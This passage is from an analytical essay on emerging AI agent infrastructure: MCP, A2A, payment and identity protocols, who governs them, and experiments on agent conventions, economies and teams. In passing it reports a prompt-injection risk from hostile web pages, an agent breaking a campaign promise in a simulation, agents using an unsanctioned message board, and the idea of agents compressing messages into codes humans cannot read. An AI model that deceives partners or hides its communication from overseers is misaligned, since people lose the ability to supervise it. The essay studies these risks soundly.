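2. Its AIs take over research, then the choice of which machines and AI systems to build, and eventually the running of companies.
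3. These AIs meet other AIs and have to decide which ones to trust. Thorough checks are slow, so they often take the risk, much as a manager keeps an employee she has doubts about.
4. Developers whose AIs create new kinds of AI, and make useful deals with the ones they meet, pull ahead of the rest.

Krueger expects the result to be an ecosystem of increasingly varied systems with no central control. Today's practice of training one big model and adapting it with instructions would give way to systems that specialise, process data locally and communicate selectively. If other agents came to rely on what these AIs set up, the ecosystem would be self-organising. Krueger considers this likely, but admits that what such AIs would build is hard to predict.

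The weakest step is probably the second, in which developers hand over the big decisions as well as the small ones. Drexler had argued that competition gives them little reason to do this. Speed matters when carrying out a plan, but quality matters more when choosing one, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer people a list of excellent options. He also expects senior people to want to keep their authority. This argument is convincing for a company that changes strategy twice a year, but would be less convincing if competitors' AIs revised their strategies every hour. An AI that its owner could simply tell to make money, without having to read a list of options, would also be commercially valuable.

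Krueger's ecosystem might not have much common infrastructure either. Very different systems that communicate selectively might rely on thousands of private arrangements, each between a few partners.

### Why the systems might stay apart

The most obvious obstacle to common infrastructure is that companies can profit from keeping their systems separate. When a service becomes more valuable with every user, its owner has a strong incentive to make leaving difficult, for example by refusing to let users take their contacts and records to a rival. Marro and Torr describe how this has shaped the internet, where open protocols carry data between closed platforms. To counter this kind of lock-in, the European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to disclose the specifications of some of its protocols, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large messaging services to work with smaller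 ones. But such rules cover particular sectors and usually arrive after one company has become dominant.

Marro and Torr think agents will get around the closed platforms without waiting for the law. A platform that offers no interface for programs still has a website for people, and an agent can read pages, fill in forms and click buttons. Agents' success rate on WebArena, a test of such tasks, rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, not far below the human score of 78.24%. Marro and Torr conclude that agents make interoperability "effectively unavoidable".

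That conclusion is too strong, because WebArena consists of test sites that researchers set up, which aren't designed to keep agents out. A real platform can suspend accounts, require visitors to prove they are human, or sue under terms of service that forbid automated access. Agents have made these barriers more expensive to maintain, but a company that earns enough from the barriers will pay to keep them.

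Security risks can also keep honest companies from connecting their systems. An attacker can build a web page that tricks an agent into revealing a password, and every new connection gives attackers another way in. If a link to an unfamiliar company earns 5 euros a month but carries a 1 in 1,000 monthly risk of a 10,000-euro theft, the expected loss is 10 euros a month, so the owner should refuse the link. Checking strangers costs money, and partners who trust each other can skip most checks, so agents might do business mainly within small private groups.

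The same calculation can favour a shared layer. If an identity service reduced the risk to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to 1 euro, and the link would be worth having as long as the service cost less than 4 euros a month. Systems that are wary of strangers therefore stay isolated until a service can vouch for those strangers, and then they come to depend on that service.

Governments may divide the layer along national lines. They could require agents to use domestic data centres, payment services and proofs of identity, for security or to protect local firms. Lock-in would then happen separately in each bloc. In Arthur's example, drivers on an island gradually settle on one side of the road. Two islands without a bridge between them could easily settle on different sides. The blocs could still trade, since three blocs with one standard each need only three gateways to translate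 between them. But a government that controlled a gateway could close it in a dispute, which would be much harder with thousands of separate links.

One developer might also get so far ahead that its agents had little use for anybody else's. In a human economy, even the best worker gains from trade, because her time is limited. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still does better to spend the day on legal work. Software is different because, as Miller and Drexler point out, specialised programs can be copied almost instantly. The leading developer would run short of computing power before it ran short of skilled agents. It might then rent its competitors' data centres rather than buy services from their weaker agents. The hardware would serve everyone's customers, but the agents running on it would increasingly come from one company. If the leader were only slightly ahead, or ahead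 in just some tasks, it would still have reasons to trade.

### Different services, different outcomes

The shared layer consists of several services, and not all of them have to converge. Message formats are the easiest to translate, so several could coexist if most agents have regular partners. A single format becomes more likely if agents constantly deal with new partners and mistranslations cause serious problems.

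Identity and payment services are closer to Arthur's model. A credential or a means of payment is useful only where other people accept it, and each company that accepts it makes it more valuable to everyone who already has it. That should concentrate business in a few services. But they also depend on courts, banks and regulators, which mostly operate within national borders, so there might be one or two large services in each jurisdiction. A worldwide service would be more likely if governments recognised one another's credentials, as they do with passports.

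Companies share data centres for a different reason. Large ones can be cheaper to run per calculation, even if the companies using them run different software. But growth may also make computing more expensive when electricity or suitable chips are scarce. Arthur similarly expected most ways of generating power to share their market because each becomes more costly as it expands. Several large computing suppliers therefore seem more likely than one, unless a single company gains control of the scarce resources. The café owner's agent might then use three message formats and rent computing from whichever of four suppliers was cheapest that day, but still be unable to sign a contract without the one identity service that its country's courts recognise.

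## What infrastructure do AI agents share today, and who runs it?

By late 2026, AI agents had a heavily used standard for reaching tools, a newer one for messaging each other, and several early ones for identity and payment. Companies wrote most of these standards and gave them to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. The computers and models that agents run on are much less uniform. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* divides AI computing into seven layers, with chips at the bottom, models in the middle and applications at the top. The standards belong to the fifth layer, along with the agents, so two companies can use the same standard while everything below it differs.

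### Access to tools

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection.

Strategize Your Career's *What's New in MCP in 2026* (2026) describes three parts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The host is the application a person uses, the client is a connector inside it, and the server provides access to an outside service such as a calendar. If the person asks when she is free, the client first gets a list of the tools that the calendar's server offers. The model picks one, the client sends the request with the dates, and the server returns the appointments. The server's author can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, so that the host asks the person before deleting anything. This protects her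 only if the mark is accurate, and a careless author may mark a tool that deletes data as read-only.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation had set up to hold such projects. David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who helped create the protocol, is still one of its lead maintainers. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted the protocol.

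*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits, across five programming languages, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because automated systems often download the same kit each time they test a program. A company with one agent and 50 test runs a day could account for 1,500 downloads a month.

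Tool calls are better evidence. In early 2026 Claude handled more than 1.2 billion MCP calls a month, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a talk by Soria Parra. Calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), but the volume can't be worked out from that multiple without the January count. There are also more calls than tasks, since a request to prepare for one meeting may need separate calls to a calendar, a mailbox and a document store.

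Agents' share of web traffic is hard to measure, and these figures do not give it. A website may count an agent as a person if the agent uses an ordinary browser. Counts of website visits also miss an agent's calls to a database inside a company, because those calls never cross the public web.

### Messages between agents

In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents to hand whole jobs to each other. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that fetches an account history through MCP, then uses A2A to pass the case to a billing agent authorized to issue a refund.

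*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how one agent, the client, requests work from another. The client first reads the other agent's card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it accepts. It then logs in and sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The other agent can answer at once or open a numbered task. An open task may be waiting, in progress, or paused until the client supplies more information or credentials. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client sees only what the other agent returns, so it may get a correct invoice without learning which model or tools produced it.

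Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its own similar protocol into A2A that August. The specification reached its first stable version on 12 March 2026. On 17 August, the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. Each company runs its own agents, so A2A has no central operator and nobody can switch off the whole protocol.

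A2A's reach is harder to judge than MCP's. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims more than 150 supporting organisations, use in supply chains and finance, and built-in support in the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Supporting organisations don't necessarily use the protocol, however. According to a caption in Rijo's article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, though the count depends heavily on which firms are included.

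MCP is also beginning to overlap with A2A. Its Tasks feature lets an agent give a job to another agent behind an MCP server and collect the result minutes or even months later, as ITmedia explains. A company that already uses MCP may therefore see little reason to add A2A.

### Discovery and identity

By default, an agent's card sits at a fixed address on its owner's website. This works well for a customer who already knows the website, but finding an unfamiliar supplier requires a directory. A2A's specification does not define a standard way to query one.

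Agent Name Service, which became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, is one attempt to fill the gap. It builds on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into network addresses, and on the certificates that websites already use to prove their identity. A company registers its agent under its own domain and publishes the agent's identity through DNS. A public log lets others check the record for unauthorised changes. The Linux Foundation names 11 supporting organisations and says adoption is still early.

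A2A itself has offered signed cards since version 0.3, released in July 2025. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. Neither method shows that the holder is honest, because a fraudster can register a domain too. But building on DNS gives existing authorities a way to intervene. A registrar that suspends a company's domain name would also make the agents under that name unreachable or unverifiable.

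### Payment

Agents can't open bank accounts or pass credit checks, and card fees make very small payments uneconomic. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, wrote the x402 protocol to get around both problems. It uses a response code, 402 or "Payment Required", that the web's architects had reserved and almost nobody used for decades. Assodigitale's *Nasce la x402 Foundation* describes how a purchase works:

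1. A program asks a server for some data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The program signs a transfer, usually in USDC, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar.
4. The program repeats the request with the payment attached, and the server sends the data.

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a separate x402 Foundation on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. That week the protocol's website showed 75.41 million transactions over 30 days, worth $24.24 million, between 94,060 buyers and 22,000 sellers, according to Cryptoast's *La fondation Linux mise sur x402 pour les paiements des agents IA*. The average payment was about 32 cents. At its 2025 rate of $14.2 trillion a year, Visa handles x402's 30-day total in less than a minute.

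Even that total may overstate trade between agents. Any program can pay through x402, including a simple script with no AI model, and one owner can run many buyers. Assodigitale also cites a figure from the data site DefiLlama of only about $572,000 over 30 days. DefiLlama labelled this as trading on decentralised exchanges, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing, but a gap of more than 40 times is a good reason for caution. The website's total also leaves out what agents spend by ordinary card or invoice, which could be much larger.

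Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives shops proof that a customer agreed to an order placed by an agent. The proof is a mandate, a digitally signed record of the customer's consent. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 60 organisations supporting AP2, which again shows interest more than use. Google has built x402 into AP2, so the two payment protocols work together.

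### Models and clouds

In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched platforms for business agents within two weeks of one another. All three use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* finds that they share almost nothing beneath it. OpenAI's platform runs GPT-6 Astra by default, in managed environments from Cloudflare and Oracle, and keeps its data in the United States. Huawei's runs on the company's own Ascend chips and version of Linux. Alibaba's runs in Alibaba's cloud and already has more than 100 business customers in China.

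Agents in the United States and China use the same message format despite the political divide, but they run on separate computing infrastructure. An agent on Huawei's platform can therefore call the same tool as an agent on OpenAI's, if the tool's owner and the law allow it, and a failure at Oracle would not stop the Huawei agent.

### One errand through all the services

Suppose the café owner asks her agent to hire a refrigerated van for Saturday's street market and spend no more than 120 euros. If every service were in place, the errand could go like this.

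| Step | What happens | Who could refuse or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent's software sends the errand to a model in a data centre | The model's maker or the cloud company, by closing the account |
| Tools | Through MCP, the agent reads in her calendar that the market opens at eight | The calendar company, by withdrawing access |
| Discovery | The agent finds a hire company's card in a directory and checks its signature | The directory or the domain registrar, by removing the entry or the name |
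| Negotiation | Over A2A, the hire company's agent asks for her licence number, then offers a van for 110 euros | The hire company, by rejecting the task, or the owner, by cancelling it |
| Small purchase | The hire company's agent pays 30 cents through x402 for a licence check | The seller of the check, or the issuer of USDC, by freezing the funds |
| Main payment | The café's agent presents a mandate for 110 euros, and the owner's card pays | The owner, by refusing consent, or her bank |
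| Result | The hire company's agent returns a booking confirmation | The hire company, by keeping the keys |

A company could stop the errand at each step, but the effects would be very different. If the hire company rejects the job, the agent can try another company within seconds. But if the model's maker closes the owner's account, she has no agent until she finds a new supplier, and the maker could close thousands of customers' accounts at once.

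Hardly any of these companies would have an employee watching. Software would apply rules that people wrote months earlier, such as a bank's limit on unusual payments. The owner is the person most likely to make a decision during the errand. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) describes an MCP feature that lets a running job pause and ask the user for a missing detail, which Anthropic recommends using before a charge or a deletion. Somebody still has to program the pause, and an owner who approves 30 requests a day may stop reading them.

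Nobody in the example sees the whole chain. The owner doesn't learn about the licence check unless the hire company mentions it, and the seller of the check knows only that somebody paid 30 cents. So a company can stop its own step without knowing what the whole errand is for.

### Proposals for networks without an owner

Some designers want to remove most of these stopping points. *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (Wei and Li, 2025) proposes a network called ISEK in which seven billion agents, people and AI systems, would work together as equals without a central operator. Someone would publish a task, and a manager agent would split it up, recruit other agents, check their work and pay them in the network's own token. The agents would then rate one another.

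The mathematics suggests that the design is far from ready. To find workers, each agent passes a request on to its neighbours. Wei and Li estimate the number of agents reached after t rounds as

s(t) ≈ N × (1 − exp(−p × d × t / N))

where N is the number of agents in the network, d the average number of neighbours and p the chance of passing the request to each of them. They describe the early spread as exponential. But with a billion agents, 20 neighbours each and a p of 0.5, the formula gives 10 agents after one round and 100 after ten, which is a steady ten per round. If each recipient did pass the request to ten new agents, it would reach a billion in nine rounds, at a cost of about a billion messages for every request. ISEK would limit how far a request can travel, which saves messages but means that most agents never receive it.

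Deposits raise another problem. Before an agent takes a job it must lock up tokens, and the amount is

deposit = base × complexity × (1 − rating)

With a base of 100 tokens and a complexity of 2, an agent rated 0.2 deposits 160 tokens and an agent rated 0.9 deposits only 20. An agent with a perfect rating of 1 deposits nothing, so it could cheat on the most valuable job on the network and lose only its reputation.

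Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, worries instead that an agent which plans its own work, carries it out and judges the result is accountable to nobody. In his proposed network, NetX, some agents would set the terms of a job, others would do the work, and others would check it before releasing the result. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, would record each stage. Ruan uses a cross-border financial settlement to illustrate how the parts would fit together, but this is a design exercise and doesn't measure how often the checking agents would miss a fraud.

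Both proposals come from foundations that promote their own tokens, so their forecasts deserve some scepticism. Although Wei and Li call ISEK self-organising, people would have designed its recruitment, payments and ratings. If somebody built it as described, agents would share infrastructure in which fewer companies could intervene.

### How concentrated is the layer?

A few bodies control most of the standards. The Linux Foundation is the parent organisation for MCP, A2A, x402 and Agent Name Service. Amazon Web Services, Google and Cloudflare are top-tier members of both the Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) appointed David Nalley, a director at Amazon Web Services, to chair its governing board. By October the foundation had ten projects, up from three at its launch, after gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba.

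Membership extends beyond the boards. By May the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 180 members, including Consumer Reports, the government of New South Wales and the US Army, and Huawei had joined earlier in the year. But a member's influence in such bodies depends partly on money and rank. In the x402 Foundation, premier members can appoint someone to the governing board, which decides on budgets and business matters, according to EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026).

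Commentators disagree about how much power a protocol gives the company that wrote it. Faisal writes that Anthropic, through MCP, owns the layer every rival agent has to use. AI Central argues that Anthropic and Google gave up any say over how others use their protocols. AI Central is closer to the truth, since Anthropic can't charge a rival for using MCP or forbid it to. But writing a protocol still brings some advantages. An Anthropic engineer helps to lead MCP's development. OpenAI modelled Open Responses, which it gave to the foundation in October, on its own programming interface. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that this makes it easy for customers to move programs to OpenAI as well as away from it.

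The companies that run the services have more power than the foundation. If the foundation published a version of MCP that Google disliked, Google could keep using the old one, though it might lose partners who moved to the new one. If a model supplier or cloud company cuts off a small firm, the firm's agents can't work again until it finds another supplier. There are few such suppliers at the top of the market, but they are split between American and Chinese platforms, so no single company could shut down the whole layer.

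### Which grade this amounts to

MCP is the clearest example of shared infrastructure, because one MCP server can work with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. If a popular calendar's server fails, agents built on all three lose access to the calendar until the company's engineers repair the server. The large cloud companies probably also provide shared infrastructure, at least within their own markets, and A2A may be shared in some supply chains. Agent Name Service is too new to count as shared infrastructure, and x402 carries too little money for its failure to matter much outside a small group of users.

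People started each of these services and decide what goes into its next version, so none of them is evidence of self-organisation. They are even further from self-maintenance, since engineers keep the servers running and companies pay for the electricity.

The protocols let agents make agreements that no programmer wrote, because an A2A message can contain ordinary text. Two agents could settle on an abbreviation or a way to divide work, and their messages would still follow the protocol.

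## Can groups of agents organise themselves and do more than their members?

Two agents that settle on an abbreviation have formed a small convention, a way of acting that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to. If thousands of agents did this without being asked, and other agents came to rely on the result, that would be self-organisation. To study how it might begin, researchers have put small groups of agents into simple artificial worlds. These experiments are easier to interpret than an accident such as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, because the researchers know what the agents were given at the start.

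A group could agree on everything and still be no more capable than one of its members. Claims about what groups can achieve therefore need separate evidence, mostly from tests that compare teams with single agents.

### How a convention forms

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play the naming game. In each interaction, software picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions. The prompt didn't mention the wider group.

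All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. This took about 15 rounds of the population, or longer with Llama 2, the oldest of the four models. Groups of 200 agents settled about as quickly as groups of 24.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and dropped it 97.3% of the time after a failure. Once M is slightly ahead, agents that use it match more often and stay with it, while agents that use Q keep failing and switch. This is close to Arthur's lock-in, except that the agents can change their choice.

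Groups were more likely to settle on some letters than others. Given the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have at first. Llama 3.1 agents began by choosing Q and M about equally often, yet by their third interaction they chose M 56% of the time. The model reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M and then Q, against partners that played Q and then M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents on their first move would not have revealed this bias.

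Ashery and colleagues then let groups settle on one of two letters before adding committed agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 in 24). Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of their two letters even without committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. A few stubborn or malicious agents could therefore change a convention in some groups, but these results don't establish a general rule for how many it would take.

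The researchers supplied the letters, the scores, the memory and a series of partners. They also told each agent to maximise its own points, given what its partner did. They didn't ask for agreement across the group, so that arose from the interactions. But it required very little intelligence, because a mathematical model whose agents follow a few fixed rules converges in much the same way. We can therefore explain the convergence without human training data, though that data may explain the preference for A.

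If conventions form this easily, they will probably form among agents outside the laboratory too. But the laboratory conventions served only to earn points, and agents from different makers never interacted. Agents from two companies might converge more slowly if their models reacted differently to the same history.

### Loans, votes and broken promises

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether agents would start to trade, lend and bargain without being told to. They built 24 small worlds, each with six agents that ran on GPT or DeepSeek models for up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. An agent that gained no energy would run out on the thirteenth day at the latest.

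The agents could send messages, give energy to one another and elect a leader. They could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, would easily have supported all six agents, but the puzzles were hard, and the agents solved 62 across the 12 main worlds.

The agents in those 12 worlds made 86 transfers of energy, averaging about 1.6 units. In 32 cases, the transfer gave an agent enough energy to cover its next daily charge when it would otherwise have fallen short. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang identified 20 loans, counting a loan only if the agents had mentioned a debt and energy flowed back within a day. Candidates for leader offered puzzles in exchange for votes. One promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

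The election mattered more when the winner controlled who got work. In half of the main worlds, the leader assigned the puzzles, while in the other half software assigned them at random and the leader had no power. Where leaders had power, an index of inequality that combined access to puzzles with remaining energy was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaders gave themselves a larger share of the work. But fewer days passed with puzzles unassigned, and an agent's longest period without work was 1.5 days shorter on average.

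In four other worlds, energy was only a number and did not affect whether an agent could continue. Agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the comparison worlds, but they still competed for puzzles and made 36 promises of access to them. Zhang and Shang conclude that support between agents depends on survival being at stake, while competition for work does not. Their breakdown by model weakens this conclusion, because nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the two GPT worlds and all of the increase in promises came from the two DeepSeek worlds. The pattern could reflect a difference between models as much as a rule about agents.

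Zhang and Shang say that production was important too, because agents in a world without puzzles sent 83 messages but made no transfers. However, there was only one such world, and two of the 12 main worlds also had no transfers, so this is too little evidence to establish that agents need work before they will trade.

The setup included a means of transfer, elections, scarcity and, in some worlds, a leader with power over work, but it did not supply the strategies. The models had, however, learned from human writing, which is full of loans, favours, campaign promises and apologies for breaking them. The experiment shows that agents will use such practices when the rules of a world reward them, but it can't show that they would have invented lending. Stronger evidence of invention would be an arrangement with no obvious human precedent, or the same behaviour in models trained on text with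 every mention of debt removed.

### Codes without human words

Agents built on language models begin with a language that people made. To test whether agents can develop their own, researchers have trained simpler neural networks that start with none. In the usual design, a sender sees a picture and transmits one symbol to a receiver, which has to pick out the same picture from several. The symbols have no meaning at first, so with four pictures the receiver is right 25% of the time. Whenever it succeeds, a training program strengthens the behaviour of both networks, so a symbol that worked once is more likely to be used for the same picture again.

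Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni showed in 2016 that two networks could learn to play a game of this kind almost perfectly with photographs. Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni found that such networks could also communicate about images of random noise, which suggests that their symbols referred to low-level visual features that people would hardly notice, rather than to things like dogs or boats.

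These codes also tend to lack grammar. Kottur and colleagues (2017) trained agents to discuss objects that varied in shape, colour and style. When the agents had plenty of symbols, they gave whole combinations their own symbols, as if English had one word for "red square" and an unrelated one for "red circle". They combined symbols systematically only after the researchers restricted both the agents' vocabulary and memory.

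Human training data explains much less here than in the economic experiment, because nobody taught the networks what the symbols meant. The researchers did provide the channel, the symbols and the reward for success. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS use a hypothetical scenario to consider how similar communication might arise in an electricity grid run by AI agents.

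A private code would make agents harder for people to supervise. Richard Ngo (2020), an AI researcher, suggests in *AGIs as collectives* that limiting how much agents can send one another might make them easier to interpret. Donald Hobson, who commented on the essay, agreed that a limit would encourage agents to concentrate on the most important information, but pointed out that it could also lead them to compress their messages until people can't read them, since well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it. Agents that write in English have less reason to compress their messages as long as ordinary ones take few resources to send.

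### General capability from narrow agents

The experiments so far are about order, such as a shared letter or a working code. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, make a claim about ability in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, this level of ability may appear first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

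1. The skills of current models are uneven. A model may answer a question at the level of a doctoral student and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one.
2. Developers add tools and instructions that make an agent better at certain jobs and often worse at others, so agents become more specialised.
3. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs. Businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough, which keeps many kinds of agent in use.
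4. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let these agents find one another and pass on whatever they can't do themselves.
5. As more skills become available through the network, the range of tasks it can complete grows, and may in the end cover everything that people can do.

The network could reach that point gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job and assigns the parts. Tomašev and colleagues think it might even happen without an orchestrator, and that people might not recognise it immediately, so they want safeguards for whole networks as well as for single agents. If agents in the network set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

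Their main example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures from the documents, another runs code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator combines the results. No single agent in the example could have produced the report, but only because each had a different tool. A developer could give all the tools to one agent, which is what MCP is for. The example shows that connected agents can pool their access to tools, but not that a group is more intelligent than its members.

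The first step of the argument is also somewhat weaker now. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. A network has less to add when a single agent can do more. Lower cost is still a good reason to use many agents, as it was for Drexler's AI services, but it does not give the network a new ability.

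### Is intelligence social?

Ngo had made a related argument five years earlier. He argued that chimpanzees lost out to people because millions of people shared and accumulated knowledge, not because any one person was clever enough to take over the world. He expected something similar with AI. A developer that had built one AGI would want to copy it many times, and the copies would work better if they shared what they learned. He called the result a collective AGI.

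Ngo's collective differs from a patchwork, which could exist before AGI, because each of its members is already generally intelligent. The members may also begin as identical copies. Ngo gives a reason to doubt that groups are the best use of resources. The parts of a single mind develop together and fit closely, so he thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A collective's advantage is that it can reorganise itself, since changing the rules of a meeting is much easier than changing a brain.

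Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, make the boldest case that groups can do more than their members. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* argues that intelligence has always been social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the whole economy. On this view, the next great increase in intelligence will come from interactions among billions of people and far more AI agents. Sites such as Moltbook, a social network for agents, offer an early glimpse of this.

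Evans and colleagues' main evidence about AI comes from inside single models. In earlier work, some of these researchers found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate as they work, in which different voices question and correct each other. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought". Encouraging it made the models more accurate on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to do it, and it increased when training rewarded only correct answers.

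The finding is interesting, but it supports their conclusion less than they suggest. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a developer may not need several agents to have one. The models had also learned from a great deal of human argument, so the debate might be a habit they copied from people and that training reinforced. The history of human institutions is also a poor guide to the value of teams of AI agents. People have to talk to combine what they know because they can't merge their memories or read a million words in a minute.

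### Eleven voters

The simplest way for a group to beat its members is to vote. Suppose eleven agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are. Adding up the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct answers gives

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of eleven. The total is about 92%, so the group does much better than any member without its agents exchanging a word.

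Now suppose the eleven agents are copies that always give the same answer. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent, so the owner gains no accuracy by paying for the other ten.

Real agents are somewhere in between. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and make independent mistakes on the other half, the majority is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 92% = 81% of the time. Extra agents help only with the second half, so even a million of them could not raise that above 85%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If eleven independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

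The number of agents in a network is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. If agents from fifty firms call the same model, they may behave more like copies of one adviser than like fifty independent ones. Models from different makers should do better, but they have learned from much of the same writing and could share some of its errors.

### What agent teams have achieved

Agents usually need to divide work and exchange results as well as vote, which takes effort they could have spent on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured this trade-off in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and prompts, and similar computing budgets. Teams had no more than four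 agents.

Averaged over everything, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents. That average hides very large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to it | Worst team, relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
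| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are separate. One agent can read news and regulatory reports while another reads company filings and a third considers the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combines their findings. But in Minecraft, a video game about building, each step depends on the previous one. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory.

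Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent scored above about 45%. If that holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only just over a third of the variation in results it was not fitted to, so 45% is a rough guide at best. The AI models in the study are also all older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

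In the study, agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their output, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often tasks fail. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### Paying for the same amount of thinking

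Many successful teams have had an unfair advantage, because five agents that each write an answer use about five times as much computing as one. Tran and Kiela (2026), at Stanford University, removed this advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) to think with. They asked questions that required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it.

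Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for either the teams or the single agent to reason properly. At every larger budget, the single agent's score was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, it answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38% for a pair of debating agents.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a team write after reading C. Then

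I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

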